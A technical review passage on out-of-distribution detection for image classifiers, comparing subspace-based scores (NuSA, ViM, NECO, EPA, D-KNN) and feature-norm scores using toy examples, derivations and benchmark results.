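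Cook and colleagues originally added NuSA to the training loss, so it was not a post-hoc score. Their account of how it should work is inconsistent. Minimising the added term lowers the ratio for training data, which would leave familiar features mostly outside the span, but the test procedure flags inputs with a low ratio as out-of-distribution.

Their experiment is also a weak test of novelty, because the small network they trained took its inputs from a larger one already trained on all ten CIFAR-10 classes. Only the last few layers had not been trained on the "unknown" classes. They trained the small network on some of the classes and used the others as outliers. With five known classes, averaged over all 252 ways to choose them, NuSA beat several dedicated outlier detectors but lost to three, including one based on nearest neighbours.

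Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) provided better evidence for the ratio in *ViM*. They computed it on an already trained ImageNet classifier, BiT (a variant of ResNet), and it detected textures with an AUROC of 95.50%, compared with 86.92% for the best score that used only logits or softmax probabilities.

### The residual score and its principal subspace

Wang and colleagues then replaced the span of the weight vectors with a subspace fitted to the training features. They first move the origin of feature space to

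o = −W⁺b

where W⁺ is the pseudoinverse of W. This absorbs the biases, so that z = W(h − o). (With more classes than feature coordinates, the equation generally holds only approximately.) Principal component analysis (PCA) then finds the D perpendicular directions that capture the most squared length of the shifted training features. These directions span the principal subspace, and the residual score is the length of whatever part of h − o lies outside it. A longer residual means a less familiar input.

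This subspace can differ from the span of the class means. Under full collapse, training features vary only between classes, so PCA would recover the span of the class means, plus one more direction if the new origin lies outside the plane of the means. Real features also vary within classes, and PCA keeps the directions with the most variance, whether it comes from between or within classes. In the three-dimensional example, the class means give each direction in their plane a variance of 50. If the training features of every class also varied along the third coordinate with a variance of 100, the first two principal components would include that coordinate and drop a direction that separates the classes.

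The size of the principal subspace must also be chosen. The natural choice of one dimension per class is impossible for a ViT-B on ImageNet-1K, because the network has fewer feature coordinates than the dataset has classes. Wang and colleagues used 1,000 dimensions for networks with more than 1,500 coordinates and 512 for the rest, and found that performance changed little over a wide range of sizes. The weight vectors of a ViT-B probably span the whole feature space. If so, h_⊥ is zero and NuSA equals 1 for every input, but the 512-dimensional principal subspace still leaves a residual. The classifier uses the directions in that residual, but training features usually have only small components along them.

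A residual contains no information about which class an input resembles. On BiT, the residual score detected textures with an AUROC of 97.66%. On iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, its AUROC was only 76.76%, compared with 87.92% for plain softmax confidence.

### How ViM turns the residual into a logit

ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, combines the residual with the logits by inventing an extra class for OOD inputs. If r is the residual, the logit of the extra class is

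z_0 = α‖r‖

The constant α brings the two quantities to the same scale. It is the average maximum logit over a sample of training images divided by their average residual length, so on training data the virtual logit is on average as large as the largest real one. ViM appends z_0 to the other C logits, applies the softmax, and takes the probability of the extra class as its OOD score:

p_0 = exp(z_0) / (exp(z_0) + exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_C))

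The softmax turns out to be a detour. Dividing through by exp(z_0) shows that 1/p_0 − 1 equals the sum of the real exponentials over exp(z_0), and taking logarithms gives

−log(1/p_0 − 1) = α‖r‖ − log(exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_C))

The left side increases with p_0, so both rank inputs in the same order. ViM is therefore equivalent to scoring each input by its scaled residual length minus the energy score from the first section.

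The results on BiT suggest that the two terms contain different information. The table gives AUROC in per cent. ImageNet-O is a set of images selected to fool detectors, and OpenImage-O is a more varied set of 17,632 images that Wang and colleagues assembled.

| Score | Textures | iNaturalist | OpenImage-O | ImageNet-O | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 81.09 | 84.47 | 84.77 | 63.59 | 78.48 |
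| Residual | 97.66 | 76.76 | 80.58 | 81.57 | 84.14 |
| Mahalanobis | 97.33 | 85.70 | 83.10 | 80.37 | 86.62 |
| ViM | 98.92 | 89.30 | 91.54 | 83.87 | 90.91 |

ViM beat both of the scores it combines on every dataset, but on iNaturalist it came third, behind a score that compares softmax outputs with class averages (92.95%) and ReAct, which clips large activations before computing the energy (91.45%). Wang and colleagues link this to residual length. The residual adds little when OOD features lie close to the principal subspace, and the average residual length was 4.65 for iNaturalist, about 5.1 for OpenImage-O and ImageNet-O, and 8.16 for textures.

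The texture result deserves less weight than its size suggests because, according to the paper, a dataset with a single theme is easier for a particular method to exploit. The best of nine methods beat the average by 10.52 points on textures but by only 5.61 on OpenImage-O. ViM's overall advantage was also much smaller on a ViT-B/16 pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet. On that model, ViM averaged 96.23%, Mahalanobis distance 96.02% and energy 94.90%.

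### NECO and the share inside the subspace

NECO, the detector of Ben Ammar and colleagues, goes back to a ratio like NuSA's but takes the subspace from PCA, as ViM does:

NECO(x) = ‖Ph‖ / ‖h‖

Here P projects onto the first d principal components of the training features, whose span replaces that of the class means. A high ratio indicates that the input resembles the training data. Unlike the residual score, the ratio does not change when the feature vector is rescaled.

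In practice, Ben Ammar and colleagues multiply the ratio by the maximum logit. They argue that the last layer of a vision transformer needs this calibration. In their view, it also adds information about the classes and helps when the feature space is too small for a full simplex. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* treats the multiplication as optional.

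The five features of the running example show what each ingredient contributes. The subspace is the plane of the class means, and the classifier has no biases and a weight vector of length 1 along each class mean. For ViM, we assume that training features have an average maximum logit of 10 and an average residual of 1, so α = 10. The ViM column has its sign reversed, so a higher number means a more familiar input in every column except residual length.

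| Feature | Residual length | ViM, sign reversed | Ratio | Maximum logit | Ratio × maximum logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (ID) | 1 | −1.0 | 0.994 | 9 | 8.9 |
| B (far-OOD) | 3 | −28.5 | 0.426 | 1 | 0.4 |
| C (near-OOD) | 1 | −3.0 | 0.991 | 7 | 6.9 |
| D (large part outside) | 9 | −81.0 | 0.707 | 9 | 6.4 |
| E (small norm) | 0 | 1.4 | 1.000 | 1 | 1.0 |

For A, the ratio is √82/√83, the square root of the in-span share given in the previous section. The residual and the ratio both detect B and D easily. Neither separates C from A by much, and both rank E as the most familiar of the five, because E lies exactly in the plane. The maximum logit, by contrast, detects E but gives D the same score as A. Only the product ranks A as the most familiar and separates it clearly from every OOD feature.

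ViM can also use its energy term against E, but here the residual outweighs that term. If the average training residual were 2, α would fall to 5. A would then rank first with a score of 4.0, and E would drop to third, with its score still at 1.4. How well ViM balances its two terms therefore depends on how far ID features lie outside the subspace.

### NECO's results on a ViT-B/16

Ben Ammar and colleagues tested NECO on an ImageNet ViT-B/16 with five OOD datasets. These are the averages in per cent:

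| Score | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| NECO (ratio × maximum logit) | 94.05 | 27.51 |
| ViM | 93.56 | 29.46 |
| Energy | 93.45 | 30.24 |
| Maximum logit | 92.99 | 33.13 |
| NECO's ratio alone | 91.51 | 33.77 |
| NuSA | 90.92 | 36.65 |
| Residual | 90.85 | 37.66 |

On its own, the ratio did slightly worse than the maximum logit on both measures. It did better on ImageNet-O and iNaturalist but worse on textures and two sets of scenes. Multiplying the two scores gave an FPR95 of 27.51%, which is 5.62 points lower than the maximum logit alone, so the geometry does improve detection, as the toy example suggests. But the 27.51% also depends on the logit and is not the performance of the geometric score alone.

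The lead over ViM is less secure. For each OOD test set, Ben Ammar and colleagues chose the number of principal components that gave the lowest FPR95 on that set. For the ViT-B/16, it ranged from 140 for ImageNet-O to 490 for iNaturalist. An operator who doesn't know what OOD inputs to expect cannot make this choice. ViM kept its recommended 512 dimensions throughout, so the margin of 1.95 points could come partly or wholly from the tuning. Ben Ammar and colleagues say that a single value would still give state-of-the-art results, and they suggest keeping enough components to explain 90% of the training variance. Their curves level off beyond a certain dimension, but they did not use that rule for the headline averages.

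The NuSA row is puzzling too. If the weight vectors span all 768 dimensions, the original ratio is constant and gives an AUROC of 50%, so the comparison presumably used a smaller subspace.

On smaller images, NECO only slightly outperformed NuSA. With a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, NECO averaged 91.27% AUROC and NuSA averaged 90.71%. NECO did less well when CIFAR-10 was the OOD set for a network trained on CIFAR-100, and its results on the Swin and DeiT transformers were mixed. The sections on inputs close to the training classes and on architecture cover these cases.

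### What NC5 does and does not imply

The argument for NECO rests on a fifth property that Ben Ammar and colleagues add to the four of neural collapse. NC5, ID/OOD orthogonality, concerns the average OOD feature, μ_OOD:

cos(μ_c, μ_OOD) → 0 for every class c

They tracked the average absolute value of this cosine while training a ResNet-18 and a ViT on CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 and house numbers as the OOD data. It reached low values in both networks, and was lower in the ViT. When they fine-tuned a ViT on ImageNet, the average was already at most about 0.2 at the start and fell only slightly, which they attributed to pretraining.

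Ben Ammar and colleagues prove that if NC1, NC2 and NC5 hold, then for some number of principal components, NECO(μ_OOD) = 0 while NECO(x) ≠ 0 for ID inputs. Both guarantees are weak. An ID input could still score 0.001, and the zero score is proved only for the OOD mean, whereas a detector has to classify individual inputs. They acknowledge in a remark that the result does not give NECO(x) = 0 for individual OOD inputs.

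The gap can be as wide as possible. Suppose the OOD features in the running example fall in equal numbers at

- (10, 0, 1)
- (−5, 8.66, 1)
- (−5, −8.66, 1)

Their mean is (0, 0, 1), which is orthogonal to all three class means, so NC5 holds exactly and the mean has a NECO ratio of 0. But each feature has a ratio of √100/√101, or about 0.995, which is higher than A's. Multiplying by the maximum logit widens the gap, because each feature has a maximum logit of 10 and so a final score of 9.95, against 8.9 for A. The three groups lie close to the class means, and their mean has a ratio of 0 only because their positions in the plane cancel.

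Similar caution applies to *Heads collapse, features stay* (2025), a study of networks that learn tasks one after another. The paper uses the orthogonality to define OOD and proves that, under neural collapse, a class is OOD in this sense exactly when the network's average output over it is uniform. In the example, the average output is uniform even though the network assigns each input to a class with near certainty.

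Inner products can cancel in this way only if the features have coordinates of both signs. In a standard ResNet the features are non-negative, so no OOD feature can have a negative inner product with a class mean, and the average can be zero only if each inner product is zero. Exact NC5 would therefore make every individual OOD feature orthogonal to the class means. It doesn't guarantee this in a vision transformer, whose features have both signs. The ViT had the lower NC5 values of the two networks, although NC5 implies less about individual inputs there.

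Ben Ammar and colleagues hypothesize that OOD features form a single cluster orthogonal to the simplex. They support this with plots of the first two principal components of a CIFAR-10 ViT, where OOD features gather near zero. Two components are limited evidence, since ten class means in a simplex span nine dimensions. Their other evidence is ambiguous. The NC1 metric for OOD data stayed high or grew during training, which they interpret as a sign that the OOD classes merge into one group. But a high value also means that features scatter widely compared with the distances between their class means, and the wider the scatter, the less accurately the mean describes any one input.

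The proof has a separate flaw because it relies on a lemma that PCA projection keeps orthogonal vectors orthogonal, which is false unless the projection keeps every dimension. For example, (1, 0, 1) and (1, 0, −1) are orthogonal, but dropping the third coordinate projects both to (1, 0). The statement about the mean doesn't need the lemma, because if the principal subspace is the span of the class means, any vector orthogonal to all of them projects to zero.

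None of this shows that NECO fails in practice. The evidence for NECO is its measured results, and the theorem adds little to them. *BootOOD* (2025) criticizes methods like NECO for making strong assumptions about the angles between ID and OOD features, and separates the two by feature norm instead.

### EPA and the meaning of "robust"

EPA, the entropy-enhanced principal angle, combines the same geometry with a different logit-based score. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *EPA*, measure the angle between a feature and the principal subspace, using the shifted origin o from ViM:

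θ(x) = arccos(‖P(h − o)‖ / ‖h − o‖)

Apart from the origin, this is the arccosine of NECO's ratio, so it ranks inputs in the same order. They then add the entropy of the softmax output, H(x) = −Σ_c p_c log p_c, which is low when one class takes nearly all the probability:

EPA(x) = βθ(x) + H(x)

A higher score means a less familiar input. The weight β is the largest entropy in a sample of training images divided by the smallest angle, so two extreme images determine it. In the running example, θ is 6.3° for A, 7.8° for C and 0° for E. Entropy corrects the mistake on E, where it is 0.83, not far below the three-class maximum of 1.10. It doesn't help distinguish C from A, because the toy classifier is practically certain about both.

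EPA performed better with o as the origin than with the global mean. Averaged over three networks and four OOD datasets, its AUROC was 92.71% with o and 90.35% with the global mean, and its FPR95 was 31.87% and 39.91%, respectively. Zhang and colleagues explain that under neural collapse the offset from o to the global mean is perpendicular to the class-mean span, so moving the origin from the global mean to o makes ID features longer and their angles to the principal subspace smaller. The angles shrink only if the principal subspace includes the direction of the offset. PCA around o will normally include it, since every training feature shares that offset, so the principal subspace can differ from the class-mean span in this way too.

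EPA's geometric part, the angle, reached 90.87% AUROC alone, compared with 82.48% for entropy alone. EPA had the best average on all three networks, about two to three points of AUROC ahead of ViM. The comparison did not include NECO.

The paper's title calls EPA a robust detector, meaning that its results hold up across architectures, OOD datasets and levels of image corruption. To test corruption, Zhang and colleagues used ImageNet photographs with eight kinds of blur and digital distortion at five levels of severity, and EPA had the highest average AUROC at each level. These photographs show familiar classes in degraded form, which OpenOOD would count as ID. No experiment involved inputs altered to deceive the detector, so "robust" should not be read as a claim about attacks.

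### Simple inputs and a crowded principal subspace

A residual can be informative but have little influence on a distance computed over the whole feature. Peng, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* that this causes what they call the simplicity paradox, in which some detectors can detect OOD photographs that differ subtly from the training classes but miss handwritten digits or sensor noise.

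The paper measures the imbalance as the variance inside the principal subspace divided by the variance outside it. For a WideResNet, the ratio was 28.27 on CIFAR-10 and 490.42 on CIFAR-100, so about 3.4% and 0.2% of the variance lay outside the subspace. The two ratios may not be comparable, because the CIFAR-100 value seems to come from a larger subspace than the one the paper describes. That subspace keeps 95% of the variance, which would give a ratio of about 19.

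The remedy, D-KNN, gives each part of the feature its own nearest-neighbour search:

1. Scale all features to unit length, and use PCA to split each feature's deviation from the global mean into a principal and a residual part.
2. Add the global mean back to each part and scale to unit length again, which yields two versions of every feature.
3. For each version, find the distance to the k-th nearest training feature.
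4. Subtract the average of that distance for ID data, divide by its standard deviation, and average the two results.

Step 4 divides each distance by its standard deviation on ID data, so that small changes in the residual still affect the score. For example, if ID distances have a standard deviation of 0.3 in the principal version and 0.02 in the residual version, an excess of 0.1 in the residual would be too small to notice in a combined distance. After the division, it is five standard deviations.

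Peng and colleagues' explanation of why a nearest-neighbour search misses a small residual is less convincing than their remedy. They argue that the residual is tiny compared with the length of the feature. But adding a residual δ to a training feature moves it by ‖δ‖, however long the feature is. The search misses the residual only if ID inputs usually lie further than ‖δ‖ from their neighbours, which depends on scatter within the principal subspace. Under full collapse the scatter would vanish there too, so the residual would be masked only if collapse were incomplete.

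The CIFAR-100 results for the WideResNet raise another difficulty (FPR95 in per cent):

| Score | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Average of seven OOD sets |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 2.8 | 58.7 |
| Energy | 0.01 | 50.6 |
| ViM | 97.0 | 86.2 |
| KNN | 31.3 | 36.8 |
| D-KNN | 2.3 | 26.7 |

The paper's main example is the drop on digits from 31.3% with KNN to 2.3% with D-KNN. Softmax confidence was already at 2.8% on digits, and energy made almost no errors. ViM accepted nearly all the digits, although it has a separate term for the residual. If the signal were just a long residual hidden by the principal subspace, ViM should have detected it. The average is better evidence for D-KNN, which improved on KNN by ten points, while the scores that did very well on digits did badly elsewhere.

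On a DenseNet, KNN already detected digits well, with an FPR95 of 1.6%. D-KNN raised this to 5.5% but lowered the average FPR95 over all seven sets from 23.4% to 17.6%.

Two other headline claims are weaker than they appear. For Gaussian noise, Peng and colleagues report a rise in AUROC from 79.7% to 94.9%, but the lower figure is for softmax confidence, and KNN had 93.4%. On an ImageNet ResNet-50, they describe D-KNN's average FPR95 of 54.6% as the best, but ReAct has 53.6% in their own table. D-KNN had the highest average AUROC there, at 85.2% against 83.9% for KNN. Its gain over KNN came largely from iNaturalist, where FPR95 fell from 62.6% to 47.0%, while results on textures and ImageNet-O got worse.

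The residual can also lose information during training. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) reports that supervised training on images from a single domain causes a particularly severe drop in the number of dimensions that features effectively occupy. If the network no longer represents a difference between two inputs in any direction, a detector cannot recover it.

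## Feature-norm scores and why unfamiliar inputs land near the origin

Feature E in the running example points exactly along a class mean and lies in the plane of the means, so cosine and residual scores both rank it as the most familiar of the five. Only its length gives it away. The simplest detector that uses length is the feature norm itself:

s(x) = ‖h‖

The norms are 9.1 for A, 3.3 for B, 7.3 for C, 12.7 for D and 1 for E. A threshold of 5 flags B and E but accepts C, the near-OOD feature. It also accepts D, which scores as more familiar than A because length outside the plane increases the norm. Under a residual score, the same length makes a feature score as less familiar.

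The norm is useful only if OOD features are shorter than ID features, which the definition does not guarantee. Many researchers have observed this difference but disagree about its cause.

### How the norm enters the logits

An inner product is the product of two lengths and a cosine. Each logit therefore splits into

z_c = ‖w_c‖ ‖h‖ cos θ_c + b_c

where θ_c is the angle between h and w_c. Yu, Shin and colleagues (2022), in *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection*, use this decomposition without the bias. Under NC2 and NC3, all the weight vectors have the same length k, and each points along its centred class mean. If the biases are also equal, the maximum logit is

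max_c z_c = k ‖h‖ cos θ + b

where θ is the angle to the nearest centred mean. Up to the bias, the maximum logit is the feature norm times the cosine times a constant. If the global mean is not zero, the same formula holds with h − μ_G in place of h, and the term w_c · μ_G joins the bias.

In the toy classifier, k is 1 and the biases are zero:

| Feature | Norm | Cosine with nearest mean | Maximum logit |
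|---|---|---|---|
| A (ID) | 9.1 | 0.99 | 9.0 |
| B (far-OOD) | 3.3 | 0.30 | 1.0 |
| C (near-OOD) | 7.3 | 0.95 | 7.0 |
| D (large part outside) | 12.7 | 0.71 | 9.0 |
| E (small norm) | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.0 |

D gets the same maximum logit as A because its extra length makes up for its poor alignment.

The energy score is within log C of the maximum logit, so it also depends on the feature norm. Softmax confidence rises with the norm too, because scaling up a feature widens the gaps between its logits. A feature in E's direction gets a confidence of 69% at norm 1, 98% at norm 3 and over 99.999% at norm 10.

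Liu and Qin use this to explain why different detectors do well on different benchmarks. Energy and methods built on it, such as SCALE, already include distance from the origin but make little use of clustering, while KNN does the reverse.

### Why familiar features grow long

*Understanding the Feature Norm for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Park, Chai and colleagues, 2023) credits *Reducing Network Agnostophobia* (Dhamija, Günther and Boult, 2018) with first using the feature norm to detect OOD inputs. Dhamija and colleagues observed that ID features tend to have a larger Euclidean norm than OOD features. Their objectosphere training increases this difference by lengthening the features of known classes and shortening those of a sample of unknown inputs.

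Liu and Qin derive the difference in feature norm between training and OOD inputs from neural collapse. In their account, training features must be long enough to spread out into a simplex. OOD inputs play no part in training, so training doesn't push their features to expand, and they remain near the origin.

The need for a simplex can't explain why features are long. NC2 only requires equal lengths and equal angles, so a simplex can have any size. Dividing the three class means in the example by 1,000 leaves a perfect simplex. The loss is a better explanation. Yu and colleagues point out that cross-entropy pushes the probability of the correct class towards 1, which requires large features and weights. But Park and colleagues found that with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, the overall feature norm falls during training while ID and OOD features remain clearly separated. The relative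 length of ID and OOD features therefore matters more than whether features grow.

The second gap is that the simplex is centred on the global mean, not the origin. If the third coordinate of every point in the example rises by 30, the class means have length 31.6 and the global mean has length 30. A feature at the global mean has not expanded, yet its norm is only 5% below that of a class mean. NCI subtracts the global mean before measuring the angle but not before measuring the norm.

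### Why unfamiliar features stay behind

The training loss doesn't reward long OOD features, but every training step changes weights that all inputs share, so OOD features could still have moved outwards along with the ID ones. Huang, Li and colleagues (2020) explain in *Feature Space Singularity for Out-of-Distribution Detection* why OOD features mostly don't.

They start from the observation that a randomly initialised network maps nearly all inputs close to a single point F*. If F(x) is the feature of input x, gradient descent with very small steps moves it at the rate

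dF(x)/dt = −Σ_m Θ(x, x_m) g_m

The sum runs over the training examples x_m. The vector g_m is the gradient of the loss with respect to the feature of x_m, and it does not depend on x. The matrix Θ(x, x_m) is the product of the derivatives of F(x) and F(x_m) with respect to the weights. It is large if a change in the weights affects both features similarly. The feature of an input moves far from F* if the input resembles the training examples in this sense, and otherwise stays close.

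In a small network trained on handwritten digits, the features of clothing images were indistinguishable from those of digits at the start of training, but the digit features then moved away faster. In a face-recognition network, more familiar images also lay farther from F*, with non-faces closest, then low-quality faces, then clear faces.

The resulting score is

s(x) = ‖F(x) − F*‖

Huang and colleagues estimate F* as the average feature of images of uniform noise. This score equals the feature norm only if F* is the origin, so it avoids the problem with the shifted simplex. They report AUROC about five points higher than other methods on two large face datasets. Their detector combined several layers, with weights fitted on a sample of the OOD data, so the result doesn't show how well the last layer works alone. The argument also depends on all features starting from one point, which is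 not true of a network fine-tuned from a pretrained one.

### Feature detectors that stay silent

*The Familiarity Hypothesis* (Dietterich and Guyer, 2022) describes the same effect by treating each coordinate of the feature vector as a detector for a learned pattern. A novel object contains fewer of these patterns, so it activates fewer detectors, which shortens the feature vector and lowers the logits. On this view, logit-based scores respond to the absence of familiar patterns rather than the presence of new ones. *T2FNorm* (2023) gives a similar explanation for networks whose activation function sets negative values to zero.

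Dietterich and Guyer trained a network on six CIFAR-10 classes and counted the coordinates with a value above 1. Images from the six known classes had about ten on average, and images from the other four had about six.

They then checked whether the silent detectors were the ones that respond to objects. They trained a classifier on eight object classes, using photographs with outlines of the objects, and replaced each object with a heavily blurred copy. A coordinate that fell when the object disappeared counted as detecting its presence, and one that rose counted as detecting its absence. For the OOD image with the lowest maximum logit, they split the shortfall in the logit by type of coordinate:

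| Effect of blurring the object | Weight for the predicted class | Contribution to the shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinate falls (presence) | Positive | 6.23 |
| Coordinate rises (absence) | Negative | 1.11 |
| Coordinate falls (presence) | Negative | 0.13 |
| Coordinate rises (absence) | Positive | 0.05 |

Presence detectors with positive weights accounted for 83% of the shortfall in the table and nearly all the variation in the score across 857 OOD images.

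Dietterich and Guyer tested three predictions of the hypothesis:

- **Maximum logit should beat Mahalanobis distance**, because it considers only the patterns relevant to each class. With six known CIFAR-10 classes, the AUROCs were 88.3% and 59.7%.
- **Hiding a familiar object should make it look novel.** Blurring the known objects lowered AUROC from 67.1% to 54.0%.
- **Training on additional classes should help**, because the network learns more specific detectors. With ten known CIFAR-100 classes, adding 80 others to the training set raised AUROC from 75.7% to 88.6%.

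The first result is weaker support than it looks, because Mahalanobis distance itself handles short features poorly. When Müller and Hein shrank OOD features to about half their length, the method classified all of them as ID. Dietterich and Guyer did not test the version that normalizes features to unit length, which does much better. The third result is more convincing because only the training classes changed, while the score and the architecture stayed the same.

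The hypothesis implies that some failures are hard to avoid. If a photograph contains a familiar object next to a novel one, the familiar object activates its detectors and the novel one goes undetected. A novel class that shares most of its patterns with a known class activates the same detectors. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls this kind of confident error the "familiarity trap".

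### Activations that shrink from layer to layer

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, explain the small norm layer by layer. Each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix, and after training these matrices respond mainly to the few directions that training inputs occupy. The representation of an OOD input lies partly outside these directions, and the next layer discards that part. If each layer kept 95% of the squared length for ID inputs and 70% for OOD inputs, 86% would remain for ID inputs and 34% for OOD inputs after three layers.

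A small norm at the last layer may therefore reflect residuals at earlier layers. This would also explain why the norm score misses a feature like D, since its residual is in the last feature vector and no later layer has removed it.

As the signal shrinks, the biases make up more of the output. Kang and colleagues found that the output then approaches the constant prediction with the lowest average training loss. For a classifier, this prediction is the frequency of each class in the training data.

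The experiments covered eight datasets of images and text and three loss functions. The more easily a separate model could tell the test inputs from the training inputs, the closer the network's predictions came to a constant. In networks for digits and CIFAR-10, rotating the digits or adding noise to the photographs reduced the squared length of the later layers' outputs, measured before the bias and relative to training inputs. A smaller share of each representation also lay in the main directions of the next weight matrix. An ImageNet ResNet-50 showed the same trends on sketches and artistic renditions.

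Most of these inputs, such as rotated digits and sketches of dogs, show familiar classes in unfamiliar forms, so the experiments provide less evidence about new classes.

Kang and colleagues also analyse a simplified network with two classes and no biases. The argument has three steps:

1. Suppose the network fits every training example with an output of size at least γ, and the layers after layer j can lengthen a vector by at most a factor C_0. The representation at layer j must then have a length of at least γ/C_0, or the output would be too small. With enough data, roughly the same bound holds on average for new ID inputs.
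2. In a deep and wide network, gradient descent with very small steps favours weight matrices that are close to rank one, which means that each layer responds to little more than one direction.
3. If the representation of an OOD input has only a small component along that direction at any layer, the bound on the size of the final output is lower.

Under collapse, we would expect a single direction here, since two centred class means span one dimension. Kang and colleagues hypothesise that OOD representations miss this direction because training never optimises the network for OOD inputs, but the theorem does not prove this.

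The pattern has exceptions. In a network trained to estimate age from photographs of faces, blurring the images shortened the representations, but adding scattered bright and dark pixels lengthened them and raised the estimated ages. Kang and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. The familiarity hypothesis easily explains this, because the noise would activate a detector the network already had. Kang and colleagues also found longer representations for digits altered to fool the classifier.

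### The norm as the confidence of a hidden classifier

Park and colleagues offer a more formal explanation, based on the L1 norm. For the last hidden layer, take the weight vector of each class and replace every positive entry with +1 and every other entry with −1. The resulting sign vectors v_k define a second, hidden classifier whose logits are v_k · h. If the coordinates of h are never negative, the largest value that any vector of +1s and −1s can give is ‖h‖₁. It reaches this value when the +1s fall exactly on the active coordinates. In general,

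0 ≤ ‖h‖₁ − v_k · h ≤ ‖h‖_∞ ‖sign(h) − v_k‖₁

where ‖h‖_∞ is the largest coordinate, and sign(h) is +1 for active coordinates and −1 for the rest. If training aligns the active coordinates with the sign vector of the correct class, the right-hand side goes to zero, and the L1 norm equals the hidden classifier's maximum logit. OOD inputs tend to get low confidence from classifiers, so Park and colleagues conclude that they also have small norms.

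The conclusion depends on the alignment holding for OOD inputs as well. Suppose the sign vectors of two classes are (+1, −1, +1, −1) and (−1, +1, −1, +1). The feature (3, 0, 2, 0) has an L1 norm of 5 and a maximum hidden logit of 5. The feature (3, 0, 0, 2) mixes the patterns of the two classes, so its maximum hidden logit is only 1, but its norm is still 5. An OOD input might well activate such an unusual combination, and its norm would not reflect its low confidence.

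The experiments with different labels are more informative than the theorem. Park and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 images in five ways: with the real classes, with random binary labels, with each image as its own class, with each image as its own class and randomly altered, and with one label for all images. The norm distinguished OOD inputs from training images in every case except the last, where the network had no classes to tell apart.

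With each of the 50,000 training images as its own class, a full simplex would need 49,999 dimensions, but the network's last feature has 512. The feature norm still worked as a detection score, so it doesn't depend on a full simplex. This is evidence against a strict reading of Liu and Qin's account, although the features may have spread out in some other arrangement.

The labels did matter for new ID images. When the network was trained with random labels, or with each image as its own class and no alterations, the norm worked for identifying the training images but much less well for new images from the same distribution. The norm seems to reflect whatever the network has learned to separate from the rest, which may be particular images rather than kinds of object.

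### Norms from earlier blocks

If OOD signals shrink from layer to layer, the last layer should separate the inputs best. Park and colleagues did find better detection in deeper layers of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. But Yu and colleagues found that, in the same architecture, OOD images activated the last block (a group of layers) strongly and the block before it only weakly.

Their detector, FeatureNorm, therefore uses the block that seems likely to detect OOD inputs best. A block produces one grid of values, called a channel, for each pattern it detects. FeatureNorm takes the Euclidean norm of the positive values in each channel and averages these norms over the channels. To choose the block without OOD data, Yu and colleagues cut training images into a 3×3 grid, shuffled the pieces, and picked the block with the highest average ratio of the original image's norm to the shuffled image's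 norm.

For three CIFAR-10 networks, this procedure always chose a block before the last. The table gives FPR95 in per cent for FeatureNorm and for energy:

| Network | House numbers | Scenes (Places365) | Average of six OOD sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 7.1 / 30.5 | 62.5 / 43.7 | 25.7 / 29.7 |
| WideResNet-28 | 3.8 / 33.1 | 48.7 / 39.1 | 13.5 / 28.7 |
| VGG-11 | 8.8 / 53.1 | 65.3 / 51.7 | 39.3 / 46.5 |

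FeatureNorm had the better average each time, but its advantage came from particular kinds of images. It was far better on house numbers and clearly worse on scenes. Yu and colleagues attribute this to visual complexity, since house numbers are simpler than CIFAR-10 images and scenes are about as complex. Earlier blocks respond more to these low-level properties, so the norm there may reflect a difference in style more than an unfamiliar class. On AUROC, the two scores had nearly the same ResNet-18 average (94.4% and 94.1%), and energy was slightly ahead on VGG-11.

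FeatureNorm also did poorly on an ImageNet ResNet-50. Yu and colleagues suspect that batch normalisation, which rescales activations, narrowed the gap. Their disagreement with Park and colleagues about depth may arise partly because FeatureNorm uses activations at every position in the image, while the last-layer feature averages over positions.

### Which norm to use

Liu and Qin compared three norms as the extra term in NCI on an ImageNet ResNet-50. The L2 (Euclidean) norm gives more weight to large coordinates than the L1 norm does, and the L∞ norm uses only the largest coordinate. The figures are AUROC in per cent, and the first two datasets are near-OOD.

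| Score | SSB-hard | NINCO | iNaturalist | Textures | OpenImage-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angle only | 66.81 | 80.20 | 92.67 | 91.87 | 90.51 |
| Angle + L∞ | 66.81 | 80.20 | 92.66 | 91.87 | 90.51 |
| Angle + L2 | 69.12 | 81.44 | 93.96 | 92.77 | 91.73 |
| Angle + L1 | 73.90 | 83.46 | 96.95 | 96.63 | 92.98 |
| L1 norm alone | 68.80 | 68.28 | 90.86 | 88.16 | 78.47 |

The L1 norm helped most on every dataset, and the L∞ norm made practically no difference. The useful information therefore seems to lie in the combined activity of many coordinates rather than in one strong response. The comparison is somewhat coarse because each norm had only four possible weights, spaced a factor of ten apart.

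Park and colleagues found something quite different on their own ImageNet ResNet-50, which they trained with a contrastive loss. The L1 norm alone had an average AUROC of only 57.99%. Their remedy, the negative-aware norm (NAN), divides the L1 norm by the number of active coordinates, ‖h‖₀:

s(x) = ‖h‖₁ / ‖h‖₀

This is the average value of the active coordinates. The table gives AUROC / FPR95 in per cent:

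| Score | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| L1 norm | 57.99 / 95.22 | 92.40 / 43.00 |
| Energy | 90.42 / 39.62 | 86.7 / 47.2 |
| KNN | 90.27 / 44.38 | 95.5 / 27.0 |
| NAN | 92.32 / 31.59 | 94.90 / 30.10 |

NAN works because OOD inputs activate more coordinates than ID inputs do. Dietterich and Guyer found fewer active coordinates for novel classes, but their result did not hold for the smallest activations. They counted only values above a threshold, whereas Park and colleagues counted every positive value. The two results are consistent if OOD features consist of weak activity spread over many coordinates. For example, three coordinates of 4 and twelve coordinates of 1 have the same L1 norm, 12, but their NAN scores are 4 and 1.

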